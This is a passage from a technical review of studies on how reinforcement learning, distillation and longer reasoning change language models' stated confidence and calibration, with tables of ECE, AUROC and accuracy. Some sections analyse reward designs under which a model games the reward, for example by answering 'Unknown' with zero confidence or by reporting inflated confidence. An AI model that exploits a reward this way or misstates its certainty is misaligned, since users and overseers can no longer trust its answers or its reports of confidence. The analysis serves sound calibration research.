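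The assumption is safe for the trained model. If a model is completely sure of every answer, its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate, and its AUROC is 0.5. On HotpotQA, where the error rate was 37%, Damani and colleagues measured an ECE and Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. On the other datasets, where the error rate was 46%, the ECE and Brier score were both 0.46 and the AUROC was again 0.50. So confidence on wrong answers rose to nearly 100% on HotpotQA and on the other datasets, and stated confidence no longer helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

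The researchers measured the two models' confidence differently. The base model gave its confidence as part of a set format, while the researchers added a sentence after the trained model's response asking for a number from 0 to 100. Some of the seven-point rise in confidence could come from that difference.

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment on two other models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with mathematics. The table shows values before and after correctness-only training.

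| Model and training | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Same task | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| | Other tasks | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Same task | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| | Other tasks | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| Olmo 2 7B, HotpotQA | Same task | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.55 → 0.51 |
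| | Other tasks | 47.8% → 50.8% | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.56 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Same task | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| | Other tasks | 62.8% → 65.5% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.59 → 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | Same task | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| | Other tasks | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 |

ECE fell in the four rows with the largest gains in accuracy and rose or stayed level in the other six. These models' stated confidence was already very high before training, so accuracy had much more room to change. The off-task rise was four to six points in three of the five experiments and one point or less in the other two.

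Ma and colleagues conclude that correctness-only training makes overconfidence worse even on the task itself, which fits poorly with most of the table. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on five sets of problems. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and ECE for token probability fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Their conclusion comes from a variant of ECE that counts only the overconfident bins, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This variant adds up only some of the positive terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, and the 0.362 must be wrong or come from a different calculation. For stated confidence, the same variant fell from 0.426 to 0.363. AUROC did get worse, from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probability and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence.

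### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani and colleagues also tried asking for a confidence figure *q* during training and including it in the reward. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The model gets the highest average reward, *p*², when it states a confidence of *q* = *p*. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the earlier example, answer A with a stated confidence of 60% earns 0.36 on average, and answer B with 40% earns 0.16.

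Under this reward, a model can't gain by giving a nonsense answer and stating 0% confidence, even though that would be well calibrated. The nonsense answer scores 0, while an honest attempt with probability *p* of being right scores *p*² on average, which is never less. With the Brier term alone, the honest attempt would average −*p*(1 − *p*), so nonsense would score higher unless *p* were 0 or 1. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, its accuracy fell to 0% and its calibration was perfect.

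The combined reward corrects only the model's stated confidence. The model still earns the most by answering A every time, so its sampled answers would still agree 100% of the time, even on questions where it correctly stated 60% confidence.

In practice, the method worked very well on HotpotQA, with an accuracy of 62.1%, within a point of correctness-only training, and an ECE of 0.03. The next table compares it with several ways to get confidence figures for the correctness-only model. One was the average token probability of the model's answer. Another was a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal state. The one that needed the most computation was a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

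| Method | HotpotQA | Other tasks | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 0.37, 0.50 | 0.46, 0.50 | 0.26, 0.47 | 0.49, 0.52 |
| Correctness only, token probability | 0.36, 0.72 | 0.42, 0.60 | 0.26, 0.52 | 0.43, 0.52 |
| Correctness only, linear probe | 0.10, 0.55 | 0.38, 0.53 | 0.13, 0.65 | 0.30, 0.53 |
| Correctness only, second model (log loss) | 0.07, 0.66 | 0.24, 0.58 | 0.10, 0.78 | 0.33, 0.55 |
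| Correctness only, second model (Brier loss) | 0.09, 0.65 | 0.33, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.78 | 0.27, 0.57 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.03, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.68 | 0.10, 0.67 | 0.25, 0.60 |
| Correctness plus Brier, after example analyses | – | – | 0.08, 0.78 | 0.18, 0.66 |

Token probability had the best AUROC on HotpotQA, at 0.72, although it was just as overconfident as stated confidence. So after correctness-only training, token probabilities still held usable information about which answers were right, while stated confidence held none. On mathematics, token probability was close to useless. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model settles on an answer while it reasons, so the token probabilities of the final answer reflect little uncertainty.

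The second model was good at spotting errors on the tasks it was trained on but much worse on others. The Brier term transferred better, but ECE on unfamiliar tasks was still high, at 0.21. The Brier term also helped less on Qwen3-8B, where HotpotQA ECE fell only to 0.23.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the instruction, included in the training format, to analyse uncertainty before giving a number. The same instruction reduced the correctness-only model's ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the model trained with the Brier term skipped the analysis, its ECE was still 0.09.

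Before reinforcement learning, the version in the last row of the table trained on 500 solutions with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy outside mathematics was then 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples, because it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-line instruction not to do this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

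Damani and colleagues also tested a reward that gave half a point for abstaining. It reduced ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.31. Such a reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above one half.

### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma and colleagues argue that they do. Suppose a model is overconfident on a question, and its right responses state higher confidence on average than its wrong ones. Training that makes right responses more common then raises average confidence, and training that makes confident responses rarer lowers accuracy. Let *R* be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, let φ be the confidence attached to the response, and let *c* be the average confidence on the question. For a calibration loss ℓ, they show that the inner product of the two training directions is

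$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R, \varphi).$$

The derivative is positive when the model is overconfident, and the covariance is positive by assumption. The inner product is therefore negative, so the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart.

The gradient result doesn't contradict the proof that *q* = *p* is best. The proof is about the point where the reward is highest. The model is no longer overconfident there, so the conflict disappears. The gradient result is about a single step from an overconfident starting point. Even then, two directions more than 90 degrees apart can add up to a step that improves both accuracy and calibration. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) also interpret the two analyses as agreeing about the optimum.

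The conflict is also weaker than the formula suggests. The proof treats accuracy as fixed in the calibration loss, but a step that makes right responses more common raises it. If the loss is the squared gap between average confidence *c* and accuracy *a*, and accuracy is free to move, the inner product becomes

$$2(c-a)\,\text{Var}(R)\,(1-d),$$

where *d* is the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. Since *d* can't exceed 1, this is never negative for an overconfident model. Suppose a model is right in 55% of its attempts at a question and 70% confident on average, and *d* is 0.12. A step that makes right responses more common and raises accuracy by ten points then raises average confidence by only 1.2 points, and the gap narrows from 15 points to about six. This holds if each response keeps the confidence attached to it. It says nothing about other questions, where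 confidence may rise without any gain in accuracy.

The evidence is mixed on whether the Brier term lowers accuracy in practice. Ma and colleagues emphasise a fall from 40.0% to 32.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, but that is a difference of about two problems out of 30. Across their five test sets together, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The largest drop is in *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on science questions and the use of software tools. All the results below are for Qwen3-8B, except those in the first two rows.

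| Study and task | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, correctness plus Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 58.1% | 55.3% |
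| Zhang and colleagues, science questions | 74.5% | 65.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, tool use | 65.7% | 61.9% |

Seven of the eight comparisons show some loss, usually small. The loss is therefore real in many set-ups, but it varies too much to be a fixed effect of calibration.

Ma and colleagues try to avoid this drawback with DCPO, a method that gives separate rewards to the answer and the confidence figure. Each reward affects only its own part of the text. The target for the confidence figure is halfway between the attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the group's attempts that were right. Across the five mathematics sets, average accuracy was 60.8% and ECE was 0.128. Without this separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

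DCPO scores a model's stated confidence by its plain distance from the target, and Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model succeeds in 70% of its attempts at a question and can't tell the good attempts from the bad. The target is then 85% after a right answer and 35% after a wrong one. The model minimizes its average distance from the target by reporting the median, 85%, which is 15 points too high. This may be one reason results differ between studies. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DCPO had a slightly lower ECE on mathematics than the Brier term (0.122 against 0.145). In Fan and colleagues' tests, its ECE was 0.217, higher than the Brier term's 0.159 and even the 0.199 of correctness-only training.

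### Rewards that lean towards doubt or certainty

Many rewards are highest on average for an honest report, but they differ in how they punish small departures from it. Tan and colleagues arranged a series of these rewards from lenient about overconfidence to lenient about underconfidence. The Brier term is in the middle. If the true chance is 70%, reporting either 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.04 compared with reporting 70%.

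At the cautious end is a reward that pays *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, where *c* is the stated confidence. Its expected value is

$$c + (1-p)\ln(1-c),$$

which is also highest at *c* = *p*. With a true chance of 70%, however, a report of 90% costs 0.130 and a report of 50% costs only 0.047. A model that can't estimate its chances exactly therefore does better to err on the low side.

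They trained three small models, Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, on up to four question sets. The models' overconfidence broadly followed the order of the rewards. Correctness-only training produced the most overconfident models, while the Brier term and the cautious reward gave good calibration on one large set of mathematics problems. Qwen3 4B did not follow this order on another mathematics set, where many responses broke the required format. Developers therefore partly determine how confident a model sounds after reinforcement learning when they write the reward, whether or not they intend to.

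Tan and colleagues also showed that if the calibration term is too strong, a model scores better by giving up on hard questions. With a doubled Brier term, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 2*p*² − *p*, where *p* is the chance of success. This is negative whenever *p* is below one half, while a hopeless answer with 0% confidence scores zero. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing.

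| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The losses were proportionally greatest on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The logarithmic score did worse because an honest attempt has a negative expected reward unless its chance of success is above about 65%.

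The theory doesn't predict every result. Its guarantee is about the best policy, which training may not find. The doubled Brier term hardly affected accuracy on one mathematics set but reduced it to almost nothing on another. On that second set, the cautious reward also cut accuracy on easy problems from 53.1% to 33.1%, even though under that reward an honest attempt always earns at least as much as giving up.

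### Confidence figures that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model writes. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B for their confidence in answers to mathematics problems, and fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%. They prove that the training signal for each possible confidence level is at most proportional to how often the model already writes it. If a model writes "30%" once in a thousand responses, training barely makes it more likely to write 30%, even where that would be the right confidence.

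The Brier term can correct a model's average confidence without teaching it to recognise its errors. When Qwen3-8B was trained with this term, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but its confidence didn't get better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

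Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds ordinary training on examples before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a confidence figure halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result. They then balanced the examples so that low and high figures appeared equally often. The model learned the confidence figures from all the responses, but the reasoning only from the correct ones. After reinforcement learning with the Brier term, ECE was 0.086 on mathematics, compared with 0.145 without CalibSFT, and 0.182 on other subjects, compared with 0.312. Accuracy rose by almost two points in both cases.

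Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses their relative probability as the confidence instead of a number the model writes. This value can be anything between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly, without the model first having to write a better number. CREDO also gives more weight to attempts with surprising results, such as confident mistakes. In one training run on mathematics, Qwen3-8B reached 75.3% accuracy, an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 71.7%, 0.174 and 0.820 for correctness-only training. Without the extra weight on surprising results, CREDO's accuracy was 72.1%, so in this case better confidence estimates seem to have improved the answers too.

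They also found that some of the information missing from stated confidence is lost only when the model writes down a figure. For the correctness-only model, they replaced the written figure with the average of all the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. This raised AUROC from 0.820 to 0.886 with no further training but hardly changed ECE.

### A teacher that has seen the answer

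In distillation, one model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Zhang and colleagues studied on-policy distillation, using as the teacher a copy of the same model with extra information, such as a worked solution or feedback from a checker. The student writes a response without that information. The teacher then assigns a probability to every token in the response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

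This works well for the reasoning but badly for the confidence figure. A teacher that is given the solution can justifiably report nearly 100% confidence. The student learns to report the same figure, but it won't have the solution when people use it. If the student can solve 60% of such problems alone and the teacher can solve 95% with the solution, even a perfectly calibrated teacher would pass on a figure 35 points too high.

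Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of the method on two models and two tasks. Average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons. The paper describes the overconfidence gap as growing in almost every case, but its own figures show the gap narrowing in all eight, because accuracy rose by more. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with one version:

| Task | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
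|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, before | 89.7% | 31.0% | 58.7 points |
| Science questions, after | 97.2% | 49.1% | 48.1 points |
| Tool use, before | 97.1% | 64.7% | 32.4 points |
| Tool use, after | 99.6% | 67.6% | 32.0 points |

On tool use, the gap hardly changed, but the model's confidence became much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085. This measure gives no credit for ties, so the fall mostly means that nearly every answer had the same confidence.

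To correct this, they replaced the teacher's confidence figure with the share of the student's own attempts that had succeeded, and left the rest of the training unchanged. On tool use, average confidence fell to 69.9% while accuracy rose to 70.6%, nearly closing the gap. ECE was still 0.228, so the model was now too sure of some answers and not sure enough of others.

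## Longer reasoning before the answer

Users and developers can change how long a trained model reasons before it answers. This leaves the model's weights the same, so any systematic change in confidence comes from the extra text. Some well-known studies instead compare a reasoning model with a different model that answers more directly. These studies are weaker evidence about the effect of longer reasoning because the two models also differ in their training.

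### A model with its own argument in view

Writing out its reasoning could raise a model's confidence in its answer, because each token depends on the text before it. After the reasoning settles on an answer, the model gives its final answer and its confidence based on everything it has written. If the reasoning ends with "so it must be Cleisthenes", the final answer will almost certainly be Cleisthenes, whether or not that is correct.

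The effect on token probability follows from a basic rule of probability. For a question *x*, an answer *a* and the possible reasoning texts *r*,

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

Token probability after reasoning is the probability of the answer given the one reasoning text the model wrote. Sampled agreement estimates the probability of the answer averaged over all the reasoning texts the model could have written. Suppose the reasoning leads to answer A in 60% of attempts and to answer B in the other 40%, and always ends with a clear conclusion. The final answer then has a token probability near 100% every time, while sampled agreement on A is 60%.

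Some extra confidence after reasoning is justified. *CALIBER* (2026) separates confidence before reasoning, which is about whether the model can solve the question, from confidence afterward, which is about whether its particular answer is right. A model that is unsure whether it can solve an equation has good reason to be more confident once it has found a solution and checked it by substituting it back into the equation.

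In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose a formal model of unjustified confidence, which they call hypothesis lock-in. In it, a language model picks a first hypothesis, writes text that tends to support it, and reports a confidence that rises with the share of supporting text. They prove that confidence then grows with the length of the reasoning while accuracy stays the same. But the proof assumes that the first hypothesis never changes, so it can't show that lock-in happens, and they acknowledge that real models can abandon their first hypothesis.

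There is some evidence that models settle on an answer early. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cites research in which models' reflection on their own work mostly confirmed what they had already concluded and rarely changed the final answer. It also cites work that found reflection more useful.

A model's stated confidence can change as it reasons, even when its answer doesn't. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, interrupted a 32-billion-parameter model at every token while it worked out which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. It gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, throughout, but its stated confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him.

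### Blanking out the answer

The best evidence for the last step, in which the argument itself raises confidence, comes from models that answer questions about images. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested four such models with and without an instruction to think step by step. They mainly measured discrimination, scored 1 when confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one and 0 when it does no better than chance. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B without and then with reasoning. The last column is the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether it was confident.

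| Question set | Accuracy | Token probability | Sampled agreement | Asked if confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.26 | 0.71 → 0.31 |
| General knowledge | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.44 → 0.48 | 0.47 → 0.44 |
| Expert-level questions | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.11 → 0.43 | 0.38 → 0.41 |
| Mathematics | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.35 → 0.68 | 0.47 → 0.56 |

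Token probability became a much worse guide to errors on all four sets, including the two on which reasoning improved accuracy. Across the four models and four sets, reasoning also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probability in 13 of 16 comparisons, but it lowered the ECE of sampled agreement in all 16. When the models were asked if they were confident, reasoning lowered ECE in all eight comparisons on the mathematics and expert-level sets but raised it in six of eight on the other two.

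Welch and colleagues then took 3,900 general-knowledge questions on which the model's reasoning contained its answer, blanked out every mention of the answer in that reasoning, and recalculated the token probability of the same answer. The discrimination score had been 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Blanking out the answer raised it to 0.48, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Accuracy couldn't change, because the answers were fixed. So on these questions, most of the drop in discrimination came from the model having already written its answer down. The result was harder to interpret on mathematics, where removing random tokens also did harm, perhaps by breaking up the working.

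Length alone doesn't explain the effect. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on all the measures, probably because models write more about hard questions. Token probability was higher when the answer appeared more times in the reasoning, even among wrong answers.

*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar pattern in text-only models. Reasoning before answering made them more confident in the option they chose, and the increase was larger when that option was wrong. Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, since a model that is already nearly certain of its right answers has little room to become more confident.

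### Studies that find growing overconfidence

The most quoted result on reasoning budgets comes from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). The paper tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which rate many of their findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. The model had to guess each statement's missing rating, with thinking budgets from zero to 24,576 tokens. A second set of questions covered how strongly a panel of experts had classified 1,053 substances and exposures as causes of cancer.

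As the reasoning budget rose from zero to 384 tokens, the model went from 6% overconfident to 21.3% on the climate statements. On the cancer set, it went from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Lacombe and colleagues calculated these percentages by converting the labels to numbers from 0 to 3 and comparing the model's average with the experts' average. The results show that the model overrated the strength of the scientific evidence. They are not overconfidence gaps, because the researchers didn't ask the model how sure it was of its own guesses.

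Accuracy also rose and fell. On the climate statements, it was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of more than five points, so the early rise could easily be chance. On the cancer set, accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as thinking began.

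Letting the model search the web raised its accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than longer thinking. That is plausible, but the reports are public and print the label at the end of each sentence, so the model may simply have found the label.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, measured something closer to the overconfidence gap. They asked o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Averaged over five question sets, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, stated confidence rose by about five points, half as much as accuracy.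 On the factual questions in SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

They also separately analyzed the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. It rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude between low and high effort. Because the questions stay the same, the rise is good evidence that confidence grew on questions the model kept getting wrong, at least for o3-mini.

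A rise in confidence on questions the model always gets wrong doesn't show how the overall gap between confidence and accuracy changes, because it leaves out every question that more reasoning fixed. If more reasoning fixes enough questions, the gap can narrow even while confidence in the remaining errors rises. Questions that are always wrong also can't show whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

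Hiremath and Hiremath tested their lock-in theory on 47 trick questions with Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts asked for no reasoning, two or three sentences of reasoning, a structured solution, or a thorough solution with checks. Average confidence in this table is their accuracy figure plus their figure for the gap.

| Reasoning | None | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.1% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.9% |
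| Average stated confidence | 95.4% | 98.1% | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Overconfidence gap | 49.3 points | 24.9 points | 33.6 points | 24.5 points |
| Reported ECE | 0.044 | 0.104 | 0.050 | 0.015 |

The paper's claim that calibration was worst with light reasoning relies on the ECE figures in the last row, which can't be right if they cover the same answers as the other rows. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but here it is smaller at every reasoning budget. That gap halved between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, almost entirely because accuracy rose. With heavy reasoning, the model's wrong answers must still have had an average confidence of at least 94% for the overall average to reach 98.4%.

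Hiremath and Hiremath call their evidence preliminary. Only 42% of responses, including those from a larger model, contained a usable answer and confidence figure, and an unsure model may be less likely to provide them. They tested the larger model only without reasoning.

### Reasoning that lowers confidence

By contrast, Yoon and colleagues reported that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones in 33 of 36 comparisons. They tested six reasoning models and four ordinary ones from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. Each model rated its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

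That count should be read with some caution because most of the pairs are models with different training. Two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, also have identical figures to three decimal places on every question set in the main results, which suggests a copying error. Separate runs of Qwen3 avoid both problems, because the same weights can be used with thinking on or off. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step even with thinking off, so these runs compare short reasoning with long reasoning.

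| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, confidence as a phrase | 71.7% → 74.2% | 0.169 → 0.079 | 0.673 → 0.778 |
| NonambigQA, confidence as a phrase | 51.0% → 51.6% | 0.370 → 0.246 | 0.600 → 0.710 |
| TriviaQA, confidence as a number | 70.7% → 74.2% | 0.238 → 0.169 | 0.739 → 0.808 |
| NonambigQA, confidence as a number | 50.9% → 51.7% | 0.379 → 0.380 | 0.659 → 0.725 |

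Both sets consist of factual questions, on which thinking hardly changed accuracy. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence in the second row fell from 88% to about 76%, too large a drop for the change in accuracy to explain. The higher AUROC shows that the model's confidence also distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones more reliably. When the model gave its confidence as a number instead of a phrase, thinking still improved AUROC but no longer improved ECE on the harder set.

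To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove parts of the text that another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had written, and then asked that model again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Reasoning left in view | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
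| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Cutting the alternatives left only the argument for the final answer. Accuracy stayed about the same, but ECE almost quadrupled, to slightly above its level with no reasoning. The one-sided argument made the model overconfident, even though the model had also written the alternatives that were cut.

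Ordinary models also benefited when given three examples of this exploratory style. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 with no change to its weights. Making a reasoning model continue by adding "Wait" to the end of its text did not reliably help.

In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied tasks with many correct solutions, such as listing every timetable that avoids clashes or every group of numbers that adds up to a target. They compared a model's stated confidence with its recall, the share of all solutions that it found. With short reasoning, expected calibration error was above 78% in every model family. Long reasoning lowered it by at least 18.28%, and to single digits in OpenAI's models, but it remained above 56% in the open models.

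Only one of the three model families, Qwen3-8B, used the same weights with and without long reasoning. The other two comparisons were between different models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in one and GPT-4o mini and o4-mini in the other. A cleaner test stopped the long reasoning after different numbers of reflection rounds. More rounds raised recall and lowered confidence, which narrowed the gap between them.

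These errors may be large partly because of how the question was worded. Guan and colleagues asked how confident the model was "in the proposed answer". On the number task, Qwen3-8B with long reasoning found 21% of the solutions and had an ECE of 68%, which implies a stated confidence of about 90%. But 86% of the solutions it listed were correct. If the model was rating whether the listed solutions were correct, not whether the list was complete, it was close to calibrated.

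### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

| Study and task | Confidence signal | Reasoning compared | Accuracy | Overconfidence or ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welch and colleagues, image mathematics | Token probability | None, step by step | Up 7 points | ECE up 1 point |
| Same | Sampled agreement | None, step by step | Up 10 points | ECE down 11 points |
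| Lacombe and colleagues, climate statements | Guess at experts' label | 0 to 384 tokens | Up, then down | Labels too high by more |
| Mei and colleagues, graduate science | Stated | Low to high effort | Up 11 points | ECE down 6 points |
| Same, SimpleQA | Stated | Low to high effort | Up slightly | ECE up by more |
| Hiremath and Hiremath, trick questions | Stated | None to heavy | Up 28 points | Gap down 25 points |
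| Yoon and colleagues, TriviaQA | Stated, as a phrase | Thinking off, on | Up 3 points | ECE down 9 points |
| Guan and colleagues, many solutions | Stated | Short, long | Recall up | ECE down |

The clearest conflict between results comes from measuring confidence in different ways. Token probability is the wrong measure after a model has reasoned, because it then depends on the one argument the model has just written. It can rise to near certainty while agreement among sampled answers to the same questions becomes better calibrated.

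In the studies of stated confidence, whether longer reasoning narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy depends largely on how much accuracy rises. Confidence often starts so high that it has little room to grow, so the gap shrinks when reasoning produces more right answers. Reasoning can help on science and trick questions, but it mostly doesn't on SimpleQA, because a model can't deduce an obscure fact that it never learned. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that longer reasoning does not reliably improve factual accuracy.

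Accuracy doesn't explain the conflict between the SimpleQA and TriviaQA results, though. Both sets consist of factual questions, and reasoning added little accuracy on either, yet ECE rose on one and fell on the other. This may be because Yoon and colleagues turned reasoning on, while Mei and colleagues increased it in models that were already reasoning. Perhaps early reasoning turns up most of the reasons for doubt and further reasoning adds few, which would fit the failure of "Wait". This is a guess, because the studies also differed in their models, the difficulty of their questions and the way confidence was stated. Running one model on both question sets, with the amount of reasoning varied from none to its maximum, would test it.

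The editing experiments suggest that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. Removing mentions of the answer made token probability more informative, and removing the alternatives made stated confidence less accurate. Mei and colleagues found something similar when they gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for a new confidence figure. A neutral request made ECE slightly worse on average. Asking the copy to look for flaws improved ECE for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, so criticism doesn't reliably help.

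### Tests from 2026

Newer tests use harder kinds of judgement, and their results are just as mixed. *TRAPSBench* (2026) asks questions that the accompanying video doesn't answer, so the model should decline. Reasoning before answering raised the rate of declining by 4 to 13 points in one pair of models and lowered it in another. In a third comparison, a smaller reasoning budget made hardly any difference. *TRAPSBench* attributes the variation to how each model learned to reason, which is plausible, but the pairs differ in other ways too.

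*QuantSightBench* (2026) asks models to forecast quantities by giving a range. A calibrated model's 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time, and ranges that are too narrow are a form of overconfidence. More reasoning effort generally improved the ranges, but GPT-5.1's barely improved. *QuantSightBench* suggests that extra reasoning tends to narrow the ranges of already capable models without making them more reliable. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave ranges that were too narrow, and the share containing the true value fell further below the requested confidence level as that level rose. The tests don't cover the stronger models released since.

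In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models estimated quantities such as health statistics and gave 95% ranges. Across nine reasoning models, error showed no significant trend as reasoning effort increased. Four of the models showed significant effects individually, but in different directions. The ranges contained the true value at most 44% of the time for any combination of model and effort. Models that didn't reason were about as overconfident, so reasoning can't be the main cause of overconfidence on this task.

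## Larger and newer assistants

The assistants people use have gone through every stage of training, and each stage affects confidence differently. Comparing finished models of different sizes and generations shows the combined effect of these stages, but not the effect of each one. Size made little difference to the calibration of base models, but it makes a large difference in tuned assistants, mainly because the small ones are wrong so often.

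### The same confidence at every size

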